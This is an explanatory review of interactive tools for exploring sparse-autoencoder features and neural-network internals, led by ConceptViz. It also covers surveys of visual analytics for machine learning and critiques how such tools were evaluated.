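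The user picks a layer, browses its features on a map, and then tests a feature on new text and by steering. The first two steps rely on data from Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform for exploring and steering the internals of AI models. Neuronpedia has activations for every feature on 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each. The language model GPT-4o-mini generated a short description of each feature from the segments that activated it most strongly, such as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

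### Choosing a layer

The user types in a concept, and GPT-4o suggests more specific wordings, since a word like "interest" has several meanings. An embedding model then turns the query and every feature description into lists of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. ConceptViz compares the query's list $q$ with each description's list $e$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

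$$\cos(q,e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\|q\|\,\|e\|}$$

Next, ConceptViz pools the features from all 26 layers and takes the 10 best matches. It ranks the layers by how many of these matches each one contains. It does the same for the best 100 and the best 1,000, then averages each layer's three ranks:

$$\mathrm{AvgRank}(i) = \frac{r_{i,10} + r_{i,100} + r_{i,1000}}{3}$$

Here is an invented example in which three layers hold all the matches:

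| Layer | In top 10 | In top 100 | In top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 400 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 5 | 25 | 320 | 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 | 280 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

Layer 4 ranks first. Averaging prevents layer 11 from ranking first because of a handful of close matches, but it also ignores how far apart the layers are. The ranks would be the same if the layers had 340, 335 and 325 matches in the top 1,000. The best match could be in layer 20, which ranks last, and a researcher who needs only one good feature might prefer to start there.

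The number of matching features is also a poor guide to what a model does at a layer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counted SAE features that were active for only one software tool. A model with 270 million parameters had more of these features before instruction tuning than after, yet steering it remained ineffective. According to the paper, counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable. Each layer in ConceptViz has its own SAE, so a layer might rank highly only because its SAE divided one concept into many narrow features.

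### A map of descriptions

ConceptViz uses UMAP to plot the chosen layer's features in two dimensions. It groups them into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user zooms in, and labels each cluster with words that are common in the descriptions of its features and rare elsewhere. A red pin marks the query, and the matching features appear in blue.

The map's main limitation is that it positions features by the similarity of their machine-written descriptions. It ignores their directions in the model, which are what steering adds to the activations. Suppose three features have these directions:

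| Feature | Description | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | references to plants | (1, 0) |
| B | words about factories | (0.98, 0.2) |
| C | mentions of plants | (0, 1) |

The map would put A next to C and B further away, even though A and C are at right angles and A and B point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Steering with A or B would therefore have much the same effect. A cluster on the map means that GPT-4o-mini wrote similar descriptions of the features in it, but the model being studied may not store those concepts near one another.

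Using descriptions makes sense for a search tool because people search with words. Li and colleagues also point out that descriptions make their method independent of the model's architecture. However, users may mistake the map for a picture of how the model organizes its knowledge.

UMAP then adds its own distortions by reducing 3,072 dimensions to two. One participant in the user study complained that the blue matches and the gray non-matches were sometimes poorly separated, and suggested that the layout take the query into account.

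### The plant feature that responded to a factory

In the first of the paper's two usage scenarios, a domain expert searched for "plant" and accepted a longer wording that mentioned cultivation and agriculture. The matches were concentrated in the early layers, and the expert chose layer 4. The expert then zoomed in from a scientific region to an environmental cluster and found feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

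To check a description, ConceptViz samples texts and ranks them in two ways: by how strongly each text activates the feature, and by how similar its embedding is to the description's. It plots one rank against the other in an activation-similarity matrix. With four invented texts, the ranks might be:

| Text | Activation rank | Similarity rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She waters her plants | 1 | 1 |
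| The plant builds 500 cars a day | 2 | 4 |
| They planted a hedge | 3 | 3 |
| Oaks and ferns cover the hill | 4 | 2 |

The first and third texts fall on the diagonal, where the description fits the feature's behavior. The second activates the feature strongly but doesn't fit the description, so the description is too narrow. The fourth fits the description but barely activates the feature, so the description is too broad.

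For feature 983, the expert noticed a point with high activation but low similarity, from a text in which "plant" meant a factory. Like the dog on the lawn in the sheep example, this odd case showed something that a summary had hidden. The expert concluded that the feature mainly recognizes the word "plant", while associating it with botany.

Such a point can appear even when the description is right, because the similarity rank reflects the whole text, while a feature may respond to a single word. A long passage about a holiday that mentions a houseplant once could land in the same corner as the factory example. Someone still has to read the text to check whether the description is wrong.

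The expert then steered the feature while the model continued the sentence "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Strengthening the feature produced more mentions of plants and more botanical words, while suppressing it shifted the text toward the surroundings and the visitor's emotions.

LSTMVis, ActiVis and Summit offered no test of this kind. The result suggests that the feature's direction affects what the model writes, but a prompt about a garden brings out the botanical meaning whether the feature tracks the word "plant" or the concept. A prompt about a car maker would separate the two better, as would checking whether the feature responds to oaks and ferns in a text that never uses the word. Li and colleagues report neither test, nor do they report steering an unrelated feature at the same strength, which would show how much of the change came simply from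 disturbing the model.

In the other scenario, a user looked for a superhero feature and found feature 6610 in layer 11. When the user strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite hero is" with names such as "Dr. Strange". A nearby feature, 9638, responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises and that 6610 represents heroes in general. The first conclusion follows from the test, but the second would need 6610 to respond to Hercules, and the account of the scenario doesn't include this information.

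### What 12 students thought of it

The user study involved 12 undergraduate and master's students who knew something about SAEs. Each session had four 20-minute parts: training, a set task, free exploration, and a questionnaire with an interview. The set task was to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". During free exploration, the students picked their own concept, such as food or history, and tried to find and validate at least one feature for it.

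They then rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, shortened | Average | Students giving 3 / 4 / 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps me build and refine queries | 4.50 | 0 / 6 / 6 |
| Helps me identify relevant SAEs | 4.58 | 0 / 5 / 7 |
| Helps me understand how features are distributed | 4.50 | 1 / 4 / 7 |
| Helps me understand what a feature means | 4.42 | 0 / 7 / 5 |
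| Helps me verify that features match concepts | 4.42 | 2 / 3 / 7 |
| Lets me observe a feature's effect on outputs | 4.58 | 1 / 3 / 8 |
| Supports the process from discovery to validation | 4.67 | 0 / 4 / 8 |
| Easy to learn | 4.33 | 0 / 8 / 4 |
| Easy to use | 4.58 | 0 / 5 / 7 |
| I will use it again | 4.67 | 0 / 4 / 8 |

Of the 120 ratings, 116 were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. But in interviews, one student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to reveal anything useful, and another said that choosing a layer well requires knowing what different layers tend to represent.

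The study didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool. Neuronpedia would have been the obvious choice, since it already lets people search feature descriptions, test features on their own text and steer with them. Li and colleagues also don't report completion times, which features the students chose in the set task, or whether they chose the same one. So the ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz, but not that it helped them find better features or find them faster.

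Researchers could also score the students' answers against a list that pairs concepts with expert features, like the one in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do SAE research.

### Three later designs

Researchers have since tried other ways to organize SAE features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the map to features that match a list of concepts. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) keeps all the features but arranges them in levels. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) replaces the map with a ranked table.

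| Tool | Features | What determines a feature's position | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptViz | 16,384 per layer of Gemma 2 2B | Similarity of descriptions | Two expert scenarios, 12 students |
| SAE Semantic Explorer (Yan and colleagues) | About 65,000 per layer of Gemma 2 2B, filtered by concept | Similarity of directions | The researchers' own examples |
| Concept Explorer (Marcílio-Jr and Eler) | 36,864 from one layer of SmolLM2 | Similarity of descriptions | The researchers' own examples |
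| SAEfarer (Kerrigan and colleagues) | 6,144 from a news classifier | Rank in a table, based on the classifier's predictions and errors | Five PhD students |

None of the three later tools includes steering.

### Mapping directions instead of descriptions

SAE Semantic Explorer starts from a list of concepts, such as one with 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, including food and mammals. For each concept, the tool retrieves features whose descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. The tool therefore still relies on machine-written descriptions to select features, but it positions them using their directions.

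Comparing features by direction can reveal relationships that their descriptions don't show. A search for "fox" consistently returned features related to Fox News, and the nearest neighbor by direction was "wolf". A map of descriptions would probably have placed Fox News and wolves far apart. They may be close by direction because the feature responds partly to the word "fox", much as feature 983 responded to "plant".

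The tool shows a UMAP map next to a second view, called a ball mapper, which doesn't compress the features into two dimensions. The algorithm picks a feature and draws a ball around it that contains every feature within a chosen distance. It repeats this with features not yet in a ball until every feature is in at least one. Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature.

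If sugar, honey, bee and wasp lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, a ball of radius 1 around sugar contains sugar and honey, and one around bee contains honey, bee and wasp. These balls are the graph's two nodes, and they are linked because both contain honey. Yan and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma, where a node containing sugar, honey and bee marked a boundary between food and animals.

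In another example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbors by direction. UMAP distorted their closeness, but the ball mapper kept them in the same node. A weakness of the ball mapper is that its result depends on the radius. In the sugar example, a radius of 0.5 gives four separate nodes with no links, and a radius of 3 puts everything in one node. SAE Semantic Explorer chooses a starting radius from the distances between features and shrinks it until no node has more than five features, a limit users can change.

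Yan and colleagues also compared layers. On the UMAP maps, features for the first concept list were densely packed in early layers, formed two large clusters in the middle layers and came together again in later layers. They suggest that the model learns general representations first, then specialized ones, and then integrates them. The maps are weak evidence for this, because the large-scale arrangement of a UMAP map is its least reliable part. The ball mapper showed many small clusters in the middle layers instead of two large ones.

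A user who doesn't know how UMAP works could easily take the two clusters at face value. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that people may need to understand the method behind this kind of plot to read its patterns correctly, unlike with a chart whose axes show the original variables.

### When the prompt ends up on the map

Concept Explorer also maps feature descriptions. A method called HUMAP builds a graph of neighboring descriptions, takes random walks through it, and selects the features that the walks visit most often as "landmarks" for a coarser map. Repeating this produces several levels. Users can select a landmark to open a new map of the features it represents on the level below.

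Marcílio-Jr and Eler used this map to look for rare features, which they expect to find far from dense groups or in small regions. Within a punctuation cluster, they found a feature for dashes and list markers. But a feature's position on the map can only show that its description is unusual. Dashes are common in text, and even a feature that is active all the time could look rare because few other features have a similar description.

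Their published descriptions also show how an error in a description can affect the map. To get each description, they gave GPT-5-mini 16 texts and marked the activating token in each with double angle brackets. Some descriptions mention the brackets. The one for feature 9529 refers to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and the one for feature 18379 says that the word "click" often appears inside them. GPT-5-mini seems to have mistaken the prompt's markup for part of the original text.

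The map has a group of "placeholder markers" whose example is an empty pair of these brackets. At least part of this group could be an artifact, though some computer code does contain such brackets. Descriptions with the same mistake get similar embeddings, so they would end up close together even with a better layout method.

The description for feature 11714 lists file extensions, abbreviations, and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Its category is "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". The feature doesn't seem to have a single meaning, so any single position on the map would misrepresent it.

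### Ranking features by a classifier's mistakes

SAEfarer avoids the problems of maps by showing which features are associated with particular predictions. In its example, a model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For each feature, SAEfarer finds the articles that activate it and counts how many have each combination of true and predicted labels. A user can then rank the features by, for example, the share of their articles that are Sci/Tech but that the model labeled Business.

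If a feature is active on 200 articles and 60 of them have this error, its score is 30%. A feature that is active on only four articles, two with the error, scores 50% and ranks higher on much weaker evidence. The table shows how often each feature is active, so a careful user can spot high scores that are based on few articles.

An engineer at Facebook had asked for ActiVis to find interesting groups of inputs automatically. SAEfarer comes close to doing this, since each feature defines a group that nobody had to specify in advance. But the groups can be messy, because even a weak activation puts an input in the group. One feature activated most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on inputs that included the verb "shuttled" and the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise*.

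Five PhD students who worked on interpretability and knew about SAEs tried SAEfarer in two-hour video calls. They answered practice questions, then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. SAEfarer averaged 79 out of 100 on the usability questionnaire that NeuroViz's developers also used, with scores from 70 to 90. Like the ConceptViz evaluation, the study did not compare the tool with another.

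The students complained that SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activating token. When a feature had a high error rate, they couldn't always tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong label. Copying a snippet into the test box could give different activations because the rest of the article was missing. Several students also wanted to study groups of features that are active together. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for mechanistic interpretability, lets users do something similar by clustering features and intervening on a whole cluster.

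Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlations, and they don't report ablating any features to find out which ones cause the errors.

### How far to trust the features

One student told Kerrigan and colleagues that SAEfarer would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs", and the same applies to the other tools. Yan and colleagues cite research that found that many SAE features are polysemantic or low quality, that the learned features are unstable, and that SAEs are sometimes worse than simpler methods at steering. Instability is a particular problem for maps, because if a new SAE trained on the same layer learns different features, a cluster may reflect one training run more than the language model. None of the four papers tests this by comparing displays from two SAEs trained on the same layer.

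Describing a feature from its top examples also has problems. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found that the most strongly activating images poorly explained vision features that mixed several properties. They got clearer results by raising or lowering a feature and turning the altered activations back into an image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also uses interventions to write descriptions. Both papers study images, so their results may not carry over to text, but the factory in the plant example suggests that text descriptions can fail similarly.

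*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes two cases in which SAE features were useful for controlling a language model's output. In the first, the model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English response. The researchers ranked the SAE features by their activation on that response and found a strongly active one for the Chinese language. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. In the second, activating a feature for classical Chinese moved a modern story toward a classical style. However, two illustrative cases can't show how often the method works.

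The conflicting results on steering may partly reflect which features researchers choose. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that a feature's geometry predicts whether steering it will work, and cites a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, according to which steering works well only if the right features are selected. If so, users need more than a description to choose a feature, and ConceptViz would be more useful if it showed them the directions that its map leaves out.

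## What surveys of the field find

The six main systems described so far belong to a literature of several hundred papers. Surveys of this literature find that most of the recent systems help developers evaluate a model, usually with ordinary charts, and that more than half let the user change the model or its data. The surveys count papers, so they provide little information about how much people use these systems.

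### Six questions about each system

In a 2018 survey, the year before Summit appeared, Hohman and colleagues sorted work on visualizing deep learning by six questions:

- Why: to interpret a model, debug or improve it, choose between models, or teach.
- Who: model developers, model users (people with some technical background who apply existing kinds of network), or non-experts.
- What: the graph of computations, the learned weights, single neurons, activations as points in a high-dimensional space, or aggregates such as group activations and loss.
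- How: node-link diagrams, maps made by dimensionality reduction, line charts, close study of chosen inputs, interactive experiments, or algorithms that produce heatmaps and synthetic images.
- When: during or after training.
- Where: the application areas and kinds of model, and the research venues.

Interpretation was the most common motive, although researchers disagree about what it means. Hohman and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's point that an explanation can address a model's predictions without describing how the model works.

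Their survey covered CNNVis, LSTMVis and ActiVis. The same questions also fit the three later systems:

| System | Why | Who | What | How | When | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNNVis | Debug, compare | Developers | Weights, clusters of neurons | Node-link diagram, grids | During and after training | Image classifiers |
| LSTMVis | Interpret | Model users | Cells over time | Line plots, search for similar phrases | After | Recurrent networks |
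| ActiVis | Interpret, debug | Model users | Computation graph, activations of inputs and groups | Node-link diagram, matrix, t-SNE map | After | Facebook's models |
| GAN Lab | Teach | Non-experts | Samples, scores, gradients, loss | Interactive experiments, line charts | During | Small GANs |
| Summit | Interpret | Developers | Channels and links, counted per class | Node-link diagram, synthetic images, UMAP map | After | An image classifier |
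| ConceptViz | Interpret | Researchers | SAE features | UMAP map, tests on text, steering | After | A language model |

Apart from GAN Lab, all of these systems link activations inside a network to example inputs. They differ mainly in how the user picks what to look at. CNNVis and Summit organize activations by class, while the user starts from a phrase in LSTMVis, any group they define in ActiVis, and a concept typed into a search box in ConceptViz.

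Hohman and colleagues list ActiVis under model users, a category that fits most of Facebook's engineers. ConceptViz is harder to place, because people who use it to study Gemma 2 2B didn't build the model and aren't necessarily applying it to anything.

Hohman and colleagues also have no category for steering, which means changing an activation inside a trained network. The tools they describe under "interactive experiments" let people change a network's input or its training settings.

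The survey covers works from visualization and machine learning venues, as well as workshops, preprints and blogs, because much of the research was too new for journals. Only nine of the 38 works in its overview table appeared in the journal TVCG. The table lists only selected representative works, so it can't be used to estimate how common each type of research is in the field.

### Counts by stage of work

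Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, did try to count. Three PhD students went through ten years of papers, from 2010 to 2020, in the main visualization journals and conferences. They judged each paper by its title, then by its abstract, and read the full text if they were still unsure. With some earlier papers and papers from other venues, this gave 259:

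| Stage | What the system helps with | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before building a model | Improving data | 31 |
| | Improving input features | 6 |
| While building it | Understanding the model | 30 |
| | Diagnosing training problems | 19 |
| | Steering the model | 29 |
| After building it | Exploring results from static data | 43 |
| | Exploring results from data that change over time | 101 |

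"Steering" here means any interactive improvement of a model, not only adding a feature's direction to activations. One example is merging two topics in a program that sorts documents by topic.

The last two rows contain 144 papers, or 56% of the total. Yuan and colleagues write that such systems usually present a model's output to the people who need it, without showing how the model works inside. Understanding and diagnosis together account for 49 papers, or 19%, and some of these probably concern other kinds of model, since the survey covers all of machine learning. Research like CNNVis was therefore a fairly small part of visual analytics for machine learning, even at the height of interest in convolutional networks.

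Work on data quality was growing. OoDAnalyzer, for example, finds test inputs that the training data cover poorly and shows them in a grid next to other inputs. A tool like this might have led to the underwater tench more directly than a diagram of channels. Work on input features was shrinking, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to neural networks learning their own features.

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) covers visual analytics systems that help explain deep networks. The survey includes 67 papers, according to its website, and describes them along 38 dimensions. La Rosa and colleagues found that interest in the subject was growing and that the systems were becoming more complex.

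La Rosa and colleagues also found that few explanation methods were in use and that there was no standard way to connect the visual systems to the software that computes explanations. They called for more systems for end users and more confirmatory and what-if analysis, where the user tests an idea instead of browsing for one. They wanted users to be able to change the model's internals as well as its input, which is close to what mechanistic interpretability researchers do when they ablate or patch a neuron.

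### From convolutional networks to language models

The most recent counts come from *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026), which surveys papers presented at IEEE VIS from 2016 to 2025. The researchers took 198 papers from 33 relevant conference sessions and found 57 more by searching titles in 12 other sessions. They then read the papers and excluded some, including those that used machine learning only to solve a problem in another field. The final set has 184 papers, although the abstract mentions more than 200.

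Six researchers coded each paper in 24 categories covering the model, the visualization, the interaction and the actions that users took. They practiced on ten papers over three rounds of discussion. Two people then coded the same 41 papers independently and agreed 94% of the time. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because some answers are nearly always the same. For example, if two coders each marked a random 90% of papers as letting users select items, they would agree on 82% of the papers.

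Convolutional networks were the most common technique over the whole decade, at 24.5% of papers. Large language models and other transformers (the type of network behind them) came second with 19.6%. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues instead call the latter the most frequent technique, which can only be true of recent years. They describe the change over time in approximate terms:

| | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 | 2022–2025 |
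| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional and other standard deep networks | Dominant | Common | Declining |
| Recurrent networks, including LSTMs | Common | Common | Rare |
| Language models and transformers | Absent | Rare | Dominant |
| Systems for developing a model | About 80% | About 65% | About 50% |
| Systems for using a finished model | About 10% | About 20% | About 30% |
| Systems for both | About 10% | About 15% | About 20% |

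The overall shift is believable, and the sequence from CNNVis and LSTMVis to ConceptViz fits it, but the details are rough. For example, Xing and colleagues mark GANs as absent before 2019, although GAN Lab appeared in 2018. Either their collection omits GAN Lab or the trend is less exact than it appears in their table.

The change of model also changed who the systems are for and what people do with them. Developers were the main audience at first and are still common, but end users are the main or joint audience in nearly half the recent papers on finished models. These users often type instructions to a language model. Xing and colleagues found no such prompts in systems from before 2022, but list 20 papers with them from 2024 and 2025 alone. Most of these systems provide little more than a text box and the model's answer, and do not show which part of the prompt affected which part of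 the answer.

### Mostly ordinary charts, mostly at the end

Over the whole decade, 64.1% of the systems were only for developing models, 20.1% only for using finished ones, and 15.8% for both. Classification was the most common task, at 43.5%, followed by language processing at 21.7%.

The displays are usually plainer than Summit's graphs or GAN Lab's warped grid. Common statistical charts appear in 69% of papers, and tables or plots of many variables in 60.9%. Graphs and tree diagrams are less common. Users can select an item in 90.2% of the systems, ask for its details in 66.3%, and filter the data in 58.7%. In a typical session, a user might sort the sheep classifier's table and open the examples it got wrong.

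Most systems also focus on a late stage of development. Of the 118 development workflows that Xing and colleagues describe, 95 visualize model evaluation, but only 33 visualize data preparation and 27 visualize training. (They call these 118 "80%" of the systems, but 118 out of 184 is 64%.) They argue that this focus reveals symptoms rather than causes, since a high error rate often comes from bad labels or unbalanced data.

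Papers in the survey by Xing and colleagues mainly concern developers, while more than half of those in the survey by Yuan and colleagues concern people exploring results. Xing and colleagues excluded systems that apply machine learning to problems in other fields, and many of the papers on exploring results describe such systems, so the difference doesn't mean that the field changed direction after 2020.

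### How often users can change the model

Whether users can act on what they see is the main question of the 2026 survey. Xing and colleagues sorted the 184 papers by the actions they report:

| Action reported | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| A change made within the system | 60.3% |
| A change made outside it, for example in code | 12.5% |
| Only a change that users might make | 12.0% |
| None | 15.2% |

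Under these definitions, the expert who repaired his stalled network with CNNVis would probably count as acting outside the system, because CNNVis couldn't add batch normalization. Carol, who used ActiVis and decided to try other training settings, would count as a possible change. The findings from Summit led to no change. GAN Lab would count as a system that lets people change the model, even though people need its models only for learning. So the 60.3% covers very different cases and doesn't measure how many models improved.

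In the development workflows, users most often changed hyperparameters (39 workflows), the settings that control a model's size or training, such as the learning rate. They also adjusted input features (28), selected samples (25) and edited data (20). Changes to the network's architecture were rarer, appearing in about 15 papers.

Eight years after Hohman and colleagues' survey, the list of possible actions still has no category for intervening on a trained network's internals, such as by changing an activation. It includes editing labels, prompts and training objectives, but ConceptViz's steering would have to go under "others". The list of things a system can display does include a model's internal states.

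Xing and colleagues conclude that systems increasingly let users act, and estimate that at least 65% of systems since 2022 do. But they also write that about 27% of recent papers report no action or only a possible one. That matches their figure for the whole decade, so if both are right, this share hasn't fallen. They acknowledge that a system without actions may sometimes be the right design, for example for a regulator who audits a model and should not change it.

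### What became of the 2018 research directions

Hohman and colleagues ended their survey with a list of research directions, including combining interactive displays with the synthetic images and influence measures that machine learning researchers had developed. Summit did this a year later, and ConceptViz did something similar with sparse autoencoders.

The surveys also identified scale as a problem, both in what a screen can show and in what the software can process. Summit covered all of ImageNet, and ConceptViz handles thousands of features per layer. Handling large models has been harder. Gemma 2 2B is small for a language model, so the request for systems that can handle state-of-the-art networks remains largely unmet, at least by tools that examine a network's internals.

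Hohman and colleagues also wanted visualization to help detect bias and protect models from adversarial attacks. Xing and colleagues found no work on fairness in the earliest period they surveyed and a growing amount since. IEEE VIS has held a session called "Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning", and Bluff helps people study adversarial attacks, but Hohman and colleagues had asked for systems that also defend against them.

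They also hoped that people and models would work together more closely, including on creative work. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018), a shorter overview by Choo and Liu, similarly proposed generative models that users could direct. Prompts have made this common, though the progress came mostly from language models and not from new visual methods.

Evaluation has progressed the least of these research directions. Hohman and colleagues called for more studies of whether the systems are useful and usable. They also suggested involving interface designers, because many linked views can overwhelm people. ConceptViz still has six linked views, and its user study did not compare it with any other tool.

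### Why counts of papers say little about use

The percentages above are based on counts of papers, so a tool that thousands of engineers use every day counts the same as a prototype that three people tried once. Hohman and colleagues wrote that few of the systems for developers had been widely adopted, and named TensorBoard, the visualization platform that comes with Google's TensorFlow, as arguably the best known. The counts also leave out tools that companies build but never describe in a paper.

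The information about each system comes from the people who built it, usually just after they finished it. They have good reasons to report the session in which an expert found something and to leave out those in which nobody did. Follow-up papers are also rare. Kahng and colleagues planned a long-term study of ActiVis, for example, but a survey can report only that they planned it.

More surveys add little, because they draw on many of the same venues and repeat the same authors' reports. La Rosa and colleagues call the advantages of these systems "undeniable", and Xing and colleagues claim "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. Their counts are good evidence of what researchers have built and what they say users did with it. Testing whether those users would have done as well with a notebook and a list of errors requires a direct comparison. Xing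 and colleagues excluded empirical studies that don't present a system, which are the papers most likely to include one.

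## How the tools were tested with practitioners

Researchers usually test a VIS4ML system by describing what an expert or an imagined user found with it, and less often check whether the finding was true or led to a better model. Subramonyam and Hullman read 52 papers closely, including those on CNNVis, LSTMVis, ActiVis, GAN Lab and Summit, and found that only 19 describe what a user's action did to the model. Experiments with simpler models suggest that such checks matter. In one, practitioners with interpretability displays gave fewer correct answers than those with an ordinary programming notebook.

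### How the review chose and read its papers

Subramonyam and Hullman started with the 259 papers in the survey by Yuan and colleagues and added 155 from a keyword search of the same venues for 2020 to 2022. To qualify, a paper had to present an interactive visualization for analyzing machine learning, explain how using it could change a model or its data, state design goals, and include some kind of evaluation. Of the 414 papers, 76 qualified, and the researchers sampled 52 of these.

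They coded each paper as a whole, recording what its authors promised, which experts they consulted and how they evaluated the system. They also coded each insight, meaning anything a user reportedly learned about a model. For each insight, they noted what the user needed to know beforehand, which dataset and model it concerned, and what the user did next. One insight from CNNVis was that neurons in the lower layers detect simple features such as corners. One action users took after an insight was adding batch normalization. Coding each paper took two to three hours.

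Subramonyam and Hullman don't claim that their review covers the whole field, and they don't explain how they picked 52 papers from 76. They both coded the same five papers, then divided up the rest, so most papers had only one coder, although the two discussed them every week. Neither considers themselves a machine learning researcher. Their selection rules also favored papers that explain how a tool could change a model, so the share of papers reporting improvements would probably be smaller across all VIS4ML papers.

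The review also records insights as the papers describe them. For example, it lists Summit's comparison of bears as a case in which the analyst "verifies" that the network uses color, although nobody changed the fur color to check. Its counts are therefore of reported insights, some of which may be wrong.

### The experts and the data

In 40 of the 52 papers, researchers worked with experts, most often in machine learning, to find out what a tool should do. Only five papers involved both machine learning experts and experts in the field where people would use the model, such as medicine. The formative studies, which come before or during design, had 2 to 20 participants. In three papers, the authors were among the experts.

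Several teams evaluated the finished system with the same experts they had consulted while designing it. These experts know the tool well and have seen their own requests built into it, so they are likely to use it better and judge it more kindly than a newcomer would. Few papers describe recruitment or the experts' backgrounds in enough detail for anyone to repeat the study. Some are also unclear about how much expertise a user needs. One describes a tool for users who are "not conversant with complex modeling techniques" but who have to interpret residuals and parameter weights.

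The datasets were often familiar. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10, and six used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers already know a lot about what networks learn from these images, so they can adjust a display until it shows the expected pattern. Subramonyam and Hullman call this overfitting to a use case. The CNNVis team found MNIST too simple to teach them much about diagnosing a network.

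### What users did with an insight

The 52 papers divide as follows by the most concrete action they describe:

| Action | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| An expert acted on an insight | 15 |
| Only the authors did, in an example of their own | 12 |
| An expert proposed an action | 6 |
| Only the authors proposed one | 9 |
| None | 10 |

The first two rows make up the 27 papers with what the review calls an observed action, and the standard for these is generous. One of the review's examples is changing the learning rate in GAN Lab, which the invented engineer Bob did. Another is moving neurons between clusters in CNNVis, which rearranges the display and leaves the network unchanged. (CNNVis would qualify anyway, because of the batch normalization.)

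Xing and colleagues' later survey found actual changes, inside or outside the system, in 73% of papers, compared with 52% in Subramonyam and Hullman's survey. The surveys cover different years and use different definitions, so the gap may not mean much. Subramonyam and Hullman also looked for the effect of each change. Nineteen papers describe an effect, usually a change in accuracy or error, and the other 33 give no concrete evidence that the system affected a model.

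Selective reporting can also make a tool look more useful than it is. Suppose a tool leads to a useful finding in one session out of ten. A team that runs ten sessions has a 65% chance of getting at least one success to write about:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Papers rarely mention how many attempts came before the reported one. Subramonyam and Hullman name LSTMVis as an exception, because Strobelt and colleagues wrote that they had explored many possible uses before choosing their examples.

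### How the papers evaluated their systems

Every paper in the review has a case study or usage scenario, and most have little else beyond users' opinions. A paper can appear in several rows of this table:

| Evidence | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions, from interviews or questionnaires | 34 |
| The authors' own inspection of the display | 16 |
| Measurements of an algorithm's speed or quality | 10 |
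| Measurements of users' performance | 8 |
| A visual comparison with another technique | 5 |

A case study succeeds if its insights are valid, but often the only evidence that they are is an expert's opinion. Some papers treat an insight as confirmed because earlier research had found the same thing. That is reasonable support for the insight, but only weak evidence that the tool is useful, since the finding was already known.

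Only a couple of papers tested the insights themselves. In one, the researchers checked whether a user's conclusions held for other inputs and network architectures. In another, they looked for the same structure with a second method, principal component analysis.

The developers of DataDebugger, a system for correcting mislabeled training data, measured its effect directly by logging an expert's session and tracking how the accuracy of the labels changed. They could do this because each label has a correct answer to check it against, whereas a claim about what a neuron does is much harder to score.

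Subramonyam and Hullman ask future authors to report how long people needed to learn the system, what confused them, how the model performed before and after any change, and how much effort it took to find the published examples. The CNNVis paper already covers the first two. Reporting the effort would help most with selective reporting, but it requires researchers to keep track of sessions that produced nothing useful. Subramonyam and Hullman present these recommendations as tentative because they haven't tested whether following them would improve the research.

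### The case for working closely with a few experts

Visualization researchers defend small studies by appealing to design-study methodology. Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner defined this in 2012, in a passage Subramonyam and Hullman quote, as analyzing a real problem that experts face, building a system to help solve it, validating the design, and drawing lessons for other designers. Under this approach, an evaluation should test whether the design suits the people and the problem, and observing a few experts for months can reveal more about that than giving a hundred strangers a set task for ten minutes.

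Some of the best-supported design decisions in this literature were made this way, including the bundling of links in CNNVis and the use of separate panels in ActiVis. A large experiment with an early version of either system would mostly have tested a design that its intended users didn't want.

A study of this kind can support the claim that a problem is real, that a particular design choice suits the people who have it, and that someone solved the problem at least once with the tool, as in the repair of the stalled network with CNNVis. To support the claim that the tool improves models on average, or that it works better than a notebook, researchers would need many cases and a comparison with what experts do without the tool.

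The defense also applies to fewer papers than it might seem, because it holds only when an expert has a real problem, and Susan in the ActiVis paper is an invented user. The three sessions with Facebook staff fit the method better, but the findings from Summit came from its developers' own exploration.

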